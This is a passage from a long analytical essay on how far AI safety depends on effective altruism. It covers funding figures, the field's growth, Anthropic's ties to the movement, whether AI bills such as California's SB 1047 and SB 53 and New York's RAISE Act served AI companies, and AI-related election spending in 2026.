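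Critics can make the opposite mistake of treating the movement's strange beliefs as proof that AI is harmless. A writer in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* (2026) thinks that effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism, at least in their popular forms, are full of absurd ideas, and it bothers him that so many people who fear AI hold them. But he adds that the absurdity of these ideas doesn't mean "AI is fine".

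### What a shortage of experts can excuse

The defence is that the movement's ties to policy are innocent because few other experts existed. This argument is stronger for some jobs than for others. In 2023 five researchers published a RAND report on how to prevent the theft of AI model weights, and VentureBeat found that all five had strong connections to effective altruism. If 90% of the people qualified to write the report came from the movement, the chance that five authors picked at random would all belong to it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the overlap would be unremarkable. If only half did, the chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

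Half is probably too high. Information security is a large profession, and governments and banks have protected secrets for much longer than AI companies have. Companies with no sympathy for the movement also guard their weights. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told VentureBeat that his firm does so because of the business risk. A shortage of experts therefore does not explain this overlap very well.

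The shared authorship isn't evidence of capture. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was one of the five co-authors, and people who share a funder and a concern tend to write together. The movement had also recruited for this work. 80,000 Hours was advising people that securing the most advanced AI systems might be among the most useful things they could do, and Anthropic's head of security ran an information security book club for effective altruists. These ties came from the movement's deliberate effort to build the field as well as from other people's neglect of the problem. To show capture, critics would still have to examine what RAND recommended and who gained from it.

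The defence is stronger for jobs where many of the candidates did come from the movement, such as testing models for dangerous abilities in 2023. Even there, it is a reply to the charge of capture but not to the charge of conflict of interest. Suppose a town has only one engineer who can inspect its bridge, and she is married to the builder. The shortage is nobody's fault, and the town may be right to hire her, but it should still tell residents about the marriage and get someone from another town to check her calculations.

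American ethics law takes roughly this approach to scarce experts. A federal agency may let someone with a financial conflict serve on an advisory committee if it certifies that the need for that person outweighs the potential conflict. The Food and Drug Administration publishes these waivers for the committees that advise it on medicines. An agency that wanted an AI expert with ties to Anthropic could likewise explain why it had found nobody else suitable.

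This defence becomes harder to make as more people enter the field. In 2014, a government that wanted advice on the risk of losing control of AI had very few specialists to call. In November 2023 Britain chose Bengio, who had built his career in mainstream AI research, to lead an international review of the evidence on AI safety.

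## How far AI safety still depends on effective altruism

AI safety relies on effective altruist donors for more money than ever, but many of its newer researchers probably have no strong attachment to the movement, and much of the public's worry about AI has other causes. If the field has outgrown effective altruism, critics can no longer trace every warning about AI to the movement, nor can defenders excuse the movement's many ties to policy by saying there was nobody else to hire.

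### Who pays for the work

In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) reports committing $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Its technical research grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

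Estimates for the other large funders outside AI companies and governments are rougher. They come mostly from the funders' public statements and may count some money twice, because funders give to each other.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
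| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Smaller funders together | About $30 million | About $60 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 70% to about 56%, even though its own giving nearly triples. The field therefore depends less on a single donor, but not much less on the movement, because Longview, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all grew out of effective altruist or rationalist circles. The only funders in the table that clearly come from outside those circles are the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, which is one of the smaller funders. Together they account for about 2% of the money in 2025 and 15% in 2026.

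Most of that 15% comes from a foundation whose programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a researcher who wants to criticise OpenAI would hardly be more independent with the foundation's money than with Dustin Moskovitz's.

Coefficient Giving also funds many of the newcomers. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. It also approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It did so 12 days after first speaking with him. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This is a sensible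 way to spend money quickly, but it leaves much to the judgement of a few people.

The movement also still funds small, early projects. In August 2026 EA Funds, which distributes donations on behalf of effective altruists, announced a fund for new AI work that takes applications from anyone at any time. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) argues that large donors can make large grants to established organisations only if someone has given those organisations small grants first.

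### Whether governments have overtaken philanthropy

Governments began spending substantial amounts on AI safety in 2023. A 2026 dataset on the field's genealogy led its compiler to conclude that government funding overtook philanthropy at about that time. If so, effective altruist donors matter much less than the table suggests.

The dataset lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, important papers and the founding of organisations. Each row records one fact, with its year, a primary source and the compiler's confidence in it. The compiler kept individual grants separate from donors' annual totals to avoid double counting. The individual grants come to $764 million, of which governments provided about $339 million. The largest government sums are $159 million for Britain's institute and its research programmes and $74 million from ARIA, a British agency that funds speculative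 research.

Coefficient Giving's own figures contradict this conclusion. The dataset lists about $28 million for the funder's technical safety work in 2024, while Coefficient Giving reports $46 million, and the dataset has no total for the funder's AI commitments in 2025. Coefficient Giving committed $519 million to AI over those two years, more than all the governments in the dataset combined. Its commitments in August 2026 alone also exceeded the governments' combined total. Some of the government figures are announced multi-year budgets, such as Canada's C$50 million over five years, so annual public spending is lower than the total implies.

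Governments have become an important second source of money, and their contribution goes beyond grants. Britain's institute has a budget of about £50 million a year, less than a fifth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in 2025, but it has its own staff, and companies let it test their models.

The dataset also lists about $268 million of venture capital invested in safety start-ups since 2023. Two-thirds of it went to Protect AI, HiddenLayer and Lakera, which sell protection against attacks on AI systems. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, raised $50 million. These companies can survive without philanthropy if they find customers, but few customers will pay for research on how to control AI systems that do not exist yet.

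The dataset's biggest omission is what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to one such team in 2023, but the compiler left this out of the totals because OpenAI gave no dollar figure. Company spending could well exceed all the grants combined. The dataset also does not record which of the people in it belong to the movement.

### Who does the work

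In September 2025 Stephen McAleese, an independent researcher, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research. 80,000 Hours had put the total at about 400 in 2022. Even allowing for the estimates' different definitions, the field probably more than doubled in three years.

There seems to be no representative survey of how many of these people consider themselves effective altruists, but the timing of the growth suggests that many do not. The genealogy dataset's keyword count of safety preprints rose from 427 in 2022 to 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes were losing participants in 2023 and 2024, so the movement's recruits are unlikely to explain the fivefold rise from 2022 to 2024. Some of the increase may be relabelling, because "AI safety" became a more respectable term to use in an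 abstract.

Olvera, who has attended effective altruism conferences since 2017, says AI safety has built its own ways of recruiting people and is in practice becoming a separate movement. Many of the people she knows in the field work on chips, cybersecurity or nuclear risk, and would rather not call their work AI safety.

But the movement's donors paid for much of this recruitment. MATS, the research fellowship, began as a side project by students connected with Stanford, and its first cohort had five fellows. Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to the project that became MATS. The fellowship now runs more than one cohort a year, each with about 100 fellows, and says that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. At two cohorts a year, that would add about 160 people to the field annually, or one for every seven in McAleese's count, though some of them would have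 entered it anyway. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, presents MATS as a success in a letter that also discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.

The movement's influence may also be greater among founders and senior researchers than in the field as a whole. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) quotes Caleb Parikh, who listed more than a dozen prominent people in AI safety, including Evan Hubinger, Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and called them all at least "EA-adjacent". But Parikh picked people who had posted or commented on the movement's forum, which requires little involvement, and Yudkowsky was writing about AI before the movement existed. Another person in the field guessed that effective altruists made up less than a quarter of AI companies' trust and safety teams but more than 80% of the least glamorous safety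 projects. These are impressions from people who mostly know other effective altruists.

Without a survey of whether new AI safety researchers feel attached to the movement, it is hard to test Jacob Davis's charge in Jacobin that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. If most of them feel no attachment, much of the money is going to outsiders. The charge would still apply to the founders who receive the largest grants.

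### Anthropic's leaders and the label

Anthropic's leaders have done more than anyone to distance AI safety from effective altruism, at least in public. Daniela Amodei said in a 2025 interview with *Wired* that she did not identify with the term. According to Curi and Caputo, Amanda Askell, an early employee and philosopher who helps write the principles that guide the company's models, said in the same article that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

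Only Daniela Amodei can say how she thinks of herself, and people do leave movements. But Askell's claim is about the company, and it doesn't fit the record well. Askell and Dario Amodei were both among the first hundred people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. The trust that helps choose Anthropic's board started with five members, including Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny and Zachary Robinson, who now runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. At the movement's conference in early 2026, Anthropic had more staff than its main rivals combined. Anthropic had thousands of employees by then, and most of them may never have thought about the movement, but it plainly had a following among the people who set up the company.

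Anthropic has obvious reasons to avoid the label. Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud had discredited it, and by September 2026 the White House was using it as an insult at a time when Anthropic needed good relations with the administration, so the denials are weak evidence of what the company's leaders believe. But critics can go too far in discounting denials. Shultz writes that Anthropic's newly rich employees are either open effective altruists, "hiding in plain sight" or at least curious about the movement. An employee who denies belonging to the movement fits these categories as well as one who admits it.

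Many people outside Anthropic have also dropped the effective altruism label and now say only that they work on AI safety. Some local and university groups have changed their names and programmes. The new label may fairly describe what their members do, and a senator's aide doesn't need to know their moral philosophy to be briefed on chips. But one effective altruist has described a less innocent motive, which is that some organisations work on ordinary AI problems to gain credibility they expect to use later to reduce existential risk. That writer mainly worries that these organisations will come to care about the credibility and forget the risk. A legislator might worry more about taking advice from people who have not said what they ultimately want.

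The new recruits don't always pick up the older ideas, either. The same writer met people who had finished an introductory course by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Coefficient Giving funds, and who seemed not to know that existential risk was a concern. The course's introductory reading covered discrimination, copyright and privacy before catastrophe. These were only a handful of conversations, but they are some evidence that not everyone who enters through a movement-funded programme adopts the movement's beliefs.

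### The argument over making AI the movement's main mission

80,000 Hours made AI its focus in 2025, and effective altruists began to argue about what the rest of the movement was for. MacAskill described two common answers. One was that the movement had done its job and could fade away, and the other was that it should go back to global poverty and animal welfare. He also noted that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruist groups on university campuses.

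MacAskill rejects both answers and wants the movement to prepare society for artificial general intelligence in ways that AI safety neglects. His list includes the welfare and rights of AI systems, AI-assisted coups, AI-driven persuasion and the governance of space. He would devote at least 30% of the movement's teaching and, at first, about 15% of its people to these newer subjects, while the movement continued its work on global health, animals and AI safety.

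His argument uses the movement's old test of neglectedness. Some AI companies pay new technical safety researchers around $1 million a year, including shares, and fellowships such as MATS keep supplying candidates. One more researcher therefore adds less than in 2014, while hardly anyone works on AI-assisted coups. If the movement followed this advice, AI safety would depend on it less for people, but the movement would be easier to attack. Rights for digital minds were among the ideas mocked in the White House memo, and Dan Hendrycks fears that people who care about machines' welfare will give up human control.

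Arden Koehler, who directs 80,000 Hours' website, thinks AI safety still needs effective altruism. Nobody has a settled plan for making AI go well, so people working on it have to keep changing their minds, and she thinks effective altruists are trained to do that. She also expects advanced AI to raise moral questions that ordinary professional norms don't cover, when people will have strong financial and political reasons to ignore them. In her view, rationalists care more about reasoning well than about doing good, and people in the wider AI safety field are too keen to look professional.

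One critic replied to Koehler that AI safety within the movement had become a talent programme for Anthropic, and that young members were afraid disagreeing would make them look unsophisticated. This is a serious problem for her argument that a moral community helps people resist money and status. One fair test of that argument is how many members have turned down a job at a frontier AI company.

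Robinson objects to the idea that AI has taken over effective altruism. He grants that AI safety gets the most emphasis, but told the news agency AFP, in an article published by eNCA, that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He also says that global health gets much more money, which is probably right for the past decade as a whole. By the end of 2025, Coefficient Giving had committed slightly over $1 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, compared with roughly $850 million for AI, and global health also had many other donors.

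He is probably wrong about recent years. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to reach about $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The AI funders in the table gave about $500 million and expected to give about $1.8 billion in the same years. GiveWell does not handle all of the movement's health money, but other health funders would have to give a great deal to make up the difference.

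The 2026 health figure is also unusual because in July Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". The funder's largest grant ever is still for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving provided $212 million of the $276 million total, and GiveWell provided the rest.

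### Concern outside the movement

Most AI researchers have no connection with effective altruism, and many of them now take the danger seriously. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about 15% of the people contacted replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so. Open Philanthropy had funded AI Impacts, so this evidence also came partly from the movement's money, though the respondents' opinions were their own.

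Politicians of both US parties have taken up the subject too. In September 2025 senators Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced AI, including for loss of control. Blumenthal had hosted a Horizon fellow two years earlier, so his office had some connection to the movement. About three months before that proposal, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Hardly any of those 99 senators can have been following effective altruist advice, and many were defending their own states' laws on issues such as child safety and deepfakes.

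The public is also worried. Nolan and Forlini cite a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. They suggest that hostility to AI had grown since the administration began attacking the movement. One poll cannot show whether the attacks contributed, and Jacob Coxon's resignation and the AI companies' own warnings were also in the news that month. Either way, a movement with a few thousand committed members cannot account for a view held by 63% of the country.

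People can believe that AI might cause human extinction without it being their main concern. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, a research group, extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer. Women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, but few women work in AI safety, particularly in technical jobs. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First thinks protests will grow around jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and says of the people who join them, "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet."

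Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, shows how the two kinds of concern can combine. He had spent decades attacking the power of billionaires, so he had reason to distrust AI companies without any prompting from effective altruists. In February 2026 he went to MIRI's offices in Berkeley to talk with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the risk of human extinction from AI.

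## Whether the policies served AI companies

We can test the charge that effective altruism has helped AI companies capture their own regulation. If the movement's network serves the companies, they should support the measures it backs and earn more when those measures pass. If the network acts on its stated fear of catastrophe, it should often back measures that would cost the companies money, and the companies should often oppose them.

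The test is imperfect, because a company may support a weak bill to prevent a strong one. AI companies' interests also differ. A rule that hurts Nvidia, which sells chips, may help Anthropic, which buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers.

### Licences for AI developers

The best early evidence for regulatory capture came from OpenAI. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models, and Microsoft endorsed licences the same month. Licensing favours companies that already have a lead and many lawyers. Other large companies disagreed. IBM told the same hearing that it opposed a new agency, Google preferred to rely on existing regulators, and Meta, which let anyone download its models, was hostile to licensing them.

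People linked to the movement were also interested in licensing. Matsakis reported that some of the new think tanks in Washington wanted limits on the development of advanced models. In the July 2023 paper on frontier AI, researchers from GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere discussed licences as one option. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group with roots in the movement, later wrote a model bill that would have required permits for the most dangerous systems. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, warned in Politico that experts funded by Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025) could lock in the advantages of OpenAI and Anthropic by pushing for licences.

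Her worry was reasonable in 2023, when the movement's researchers and OpenAI were both considering licensing. But Congress never passed a licensing law, and OpenAI changed its position. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". OpenAI had more serious competitors by then, so a barrier to entry should have helped it more, unless it had concluded that licensing would mostly hold back OpenAI itself. Its interests and the movement's ideas therefore overlapped for a year or two at most.

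### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, and a year later it tightened the rule. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy paid to launch, had studied which parts of the chip supply chain China could not replace, and some of these researchers later worked in government. According to Matsakis, groups linked to the movement were asking for further restrictions in 2023.

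Nvidia bears most of the cost of the export controls. In one quarter of 2025 it took a $4.5 billion charge after the Trump administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure, and Trump later let the company sell the H20 and then a better chip to China in return for a share of the revenue. A network that served the AI industry as a whole would be unlikely to have chosen a policy so expensive for the industry's most valuable company.

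Companies that build models are in a different position, because the controls leave their Chinese rivals with fewer chips. Anthropic has argued for stricter controls, but it could do so either because it fears a reckless race with China or because it wants weaker competitors, so we can't tell from its support which view is right.

The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in 2025, fits the capture theory better than the original controls do. It would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling their best chips to China and certain other countries. Amazon and Microsoft, both large chip buyers, reportedly supported it, as did Anthropic. Nvidia opposed it. The Washington Examiner reported that Banks's office had hosted a Horizon fellow and had written letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's dealings with China. Altman, whose company also buys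 chips, argued that a lack of high-end chips was not holding American companies back. The Senate put the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final one.

So a measure popular with people in the movement would have given some very large companies priority. Those companies, and senators who distrust China, could have wanted the measure without any prompting from effective altruists. The Act still shows that a safety policy can easily benefit companies commercially, and a think tank that recommends such a policy should say who would gain.

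### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut down every copy under its control. These rules were meant to prevent "critical harm", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

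The bill had three co-sponsors. The one with the strongest ties to effective altruism was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks runs. The other two were Encode Justice (now Encode AI), a youth group that had started out working on AI ethics, and a Californian group that campaigns on economic inequality. Supporters outside the movement included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

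The large companies mostly fought the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote letters against it, and so did trade groups that represent much of the industry. OpenAI argued that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California and that Congress should set the rules. Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against it. But Elon Musk said the state should probably pass it, although his company xAI would have had to comply. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies also asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

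Anthropic at first declined to support the bill. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to drop a planned state agency and to stop the attorney general from suing a developer over its safety plan before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this in August. His amendments removed the agency, mostly limited lawsuits before a disaster to cases of imminent danger, and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. They also removed perjury charges for false statements and exempted people who spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain of this.

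From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, describes it as the work of effective altruists who influenced legislators because nobody else had shown up. It says that almost all the relevant parties outside the movement had opposed the bill for months, and it reprints a complaint that Wiener had chosen to alienate the technology industry. Some of this is overstated, since the actors' union, which was also outside the movement, supported the bill. But if the account is even roughly right, it is evidence that the movement had great influence over the bill and used that influence against the wishes of the companies the bill would regulate.

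Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His objection fits poorly with the theory that the bill was designed to hurt small firms, since he was complaining that it did not cover smaller models.

Opponents had a better argument about indirect effects. Start-ups often build on models that Meta and others let people download. If Meta had feared lawsuits over what strangers did with its models, it might have stopped releasing new ones, and companies selling closed models would have gained customers. But OpenAI and Google sold closed models and still opposed the bill, so they evidently expected to lose more from it than they gained.

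SB 1047 is the hardest case for the capture theory to explain, because a group funded by the movement helped write a costly rule that several of the world's richest companies helped defeat.

### The laws that passed

The following year Wiener tried again with SB 53, which required much less of developers. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

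Encode co-sponsored SB 53 with the same economic campaigners and the Secure AI Project, a non-profit led by Nick Beckstead, who had run the FTX Future Fund. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed European or federal arrangements, but did not oppose the bill outright. That summer OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, for his communications about the bill, which it said was part of its legal fight with Musk. Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the main trade groups wanted a lighter law or none, though Meta called the final version a positive step.

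An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote. Most of what remained was already common practice, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta had all published their own safety frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed it in June 2025, with Encode among its supporters. The original bill would have stopped developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Trade groups for the big technology companies lobbied against it, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised it as too broad. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law, which meant dropping that ban. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. The Act takes effect in January 2027 and will require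 developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

The advocates gave up a lot on fines. For a first violation, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. Since it covered only models that cost more than $100 million, the maximum was always above $10 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million for each violation. In New York, the maximum for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can treat a $1 million fine as a minor expense, although it may care more about the bad publicity.

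Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which revived one of the duties that California had dropped. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. An audit costs more than publishing a document, and it could reveal that a company has not followed its own framework. The audits start in 2028, so nobody yet knows how strict or expensive they will be.

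*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding versions failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports a similar retreat in California, where the later bills that Newsom signed omit SB 1047's shutdown requirement, or "kill switch". One of those bills sets up a state register of AI auditors by 2029.

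This pattern supports a more plausible version of the critics' charge. Companies may have shaped the legislation to suit themselves even though they did not control the advocates, because legislators kept the requirements that companies already met and dropped those that would have made them change. But the movement's groups had first asked for the stricter version and seem to have accepted the weaker one when they could not get it, which counts against the claim that they were working for the companies.

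### Whether small firms have to comply

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for state rules that he said were damaging start-ups. The thresholds in the bills make the claim about start-ups hard to defend.

| Measure | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and anyone who spent over $10 million on a large adaptation of one |
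| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train such models |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million |

Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip when Wiener wrote SB 1047, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take one chip about 70 million hours, or a cluster of 24,000 chips about four months. At $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $140 million before salaries or failed experiments, and very few start-ups spend anything like that.

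Even some serious competitors fall well below the threshold. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap model alarmed American investors in January 2025, trained the underlying system with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. A law designed to protect the leading companies from low-cost rivals would have covered DeepSeek.

The threshold will cover more companies as chips improve, because 10²⁶ operations will cost less each year. The revenue test exempts most of them from the heaviest duties, but revenue is an odd measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory with an extremely capable model and no customers would have only the lighter duties under SB 53, although its model could be as dangerous as OpenAI's.

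Among the companies that must comply, smaller ones carry a heavier burden relative to their revenue. If the paperwork cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 1% of revenue from a company that had just passed $500 million and 0.01% from one with $50 billion. The effect is slight, and computing costs are a far greater obstacle to challenging the leaders. The argument about start-ups would become much stronger if legislators lowered the thresholds or investors demanded that every AI company follow the same rules.

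### Anthropic's support for regulation

Anthropic has more ties to the movement than its rivals do, and it has backed rules that they fought. In supporting SB 53, the company said that without legal requirements, developers might cut back on safety to compete. Commercial interest could also explain its support. Anthropic sells itself as the careful company and had published a scaling policy before its rivals had anything similar. A rule that makes every developer publish such a policy costs Anthropic almost nothing and stops rivals from saving money by not having one.

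Both explanations could be true, but SB 53 is not a strong restraint on Anthropic either way. The law was already in force in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The law lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

Anthropic has consistently supported rules that make companies disclose what they are doing, but resisted rules that would let officials stop them. In 2024 it asked Wiener to limit the state's power to act before a disaster. Two years later it wrote a federal bill with a similar limit.

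In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan's office listed the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois among those that would be "federalized". Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed. But his *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) concludes that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress changed it, because it would override so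 many state laws. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version as the FRONTIER Act.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model created a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. The bill would also override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights.

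Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, compared the two bills in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) and thought Anthropic's much weaker. He pointed out that both would make outside evaluators assess AI companies, but Anthropic's would let the evaluators certify themselves. The companies could also choose and pay them. Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

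The court procedure drew more anger. A judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the bill does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, but the judge would still hear about that harm, because the department would have to prove that the model threatened mass casualties or enormous damage. I would worry less about delay here than in an ordinary lawsuit only if a court could act within hours, which is unlikely because the draft requires a detailed case.

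Hashim thought Anthropic's bill was better than the FRONTIER Act on protecting models from theft, on models that escape containment and on the risks of using AI to automate AI research. But it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would override state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules, and Congress is slow. Calvin thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

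Anthropic defended the bill as "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

The bill is good evidence that Anthropic looks after its own interests when it writes rules, but poor evidence that the movement's network helps it do so, because people from that network led the criticism. Encode and Transformer, which both take money from the network's funders, criticised the company within days, a month before its stock market listing.

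### Lobbying and election spending

In 2025 Meta and Google together spent about seven times as much on lobbying as Anthropic and OpenAI did, but election spending in 2026 was much more even.

Leading the Future, a group of political committees that wants light regulation and one national rulebook, launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later. Both networks have one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates.

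Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the non-profit behind the second network, in February 2026. The group's priorities included chip export controls and opposition to overriding state laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). In July Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift and said neither could be used to influence the election of any candidate. Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million himself.

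The restriction on Anthropic's gifts matters less than it may seem, because if Anthropic pays for the group's research and policy advertising, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) put the group's total above $80 million three weeks before the second gift, so Anthropic's $40 million would be at most about 40% of the money raised by late July. The non-profit does not have to name its other donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from effective altruists.

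According to Citation Needed, a project by the writer Molly White that tracks official campaign filings, Leading the Future's three committees had raised $75.8 million and spent $24.7 million on races by July 2026. Public First's three committees had spent $20.8 million but reported raising only $9.2 million. Some of the gap may come from filing dates, but the reported donations alone would badly understate the size of Public First's network.

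| | Industry side | Safety and populist side |
|---|---|---|
| Main groups | Leading the Future | Public First, Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together |
| Spending on candidates by 6 November 2026 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |

Gage (2026) compared the two sides in *The AI factions* using these totals from federal filings. The safety and populist groups outspent their opponents by about 1.6 to one, which is evidence against the view that a few worried people faced an industry with unlimited money. But effective altruists did not control all of the groups on that side. Guardrails Alliance draws on technology workers and teachers' unions, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. Both groups are mainly concerned with who controls AI.

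Some of the money did come from the movement's members. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruist community, told Axios that he started giving because he feared that Leading the Future would frighten politicians into silence. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) also reported that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff objected.

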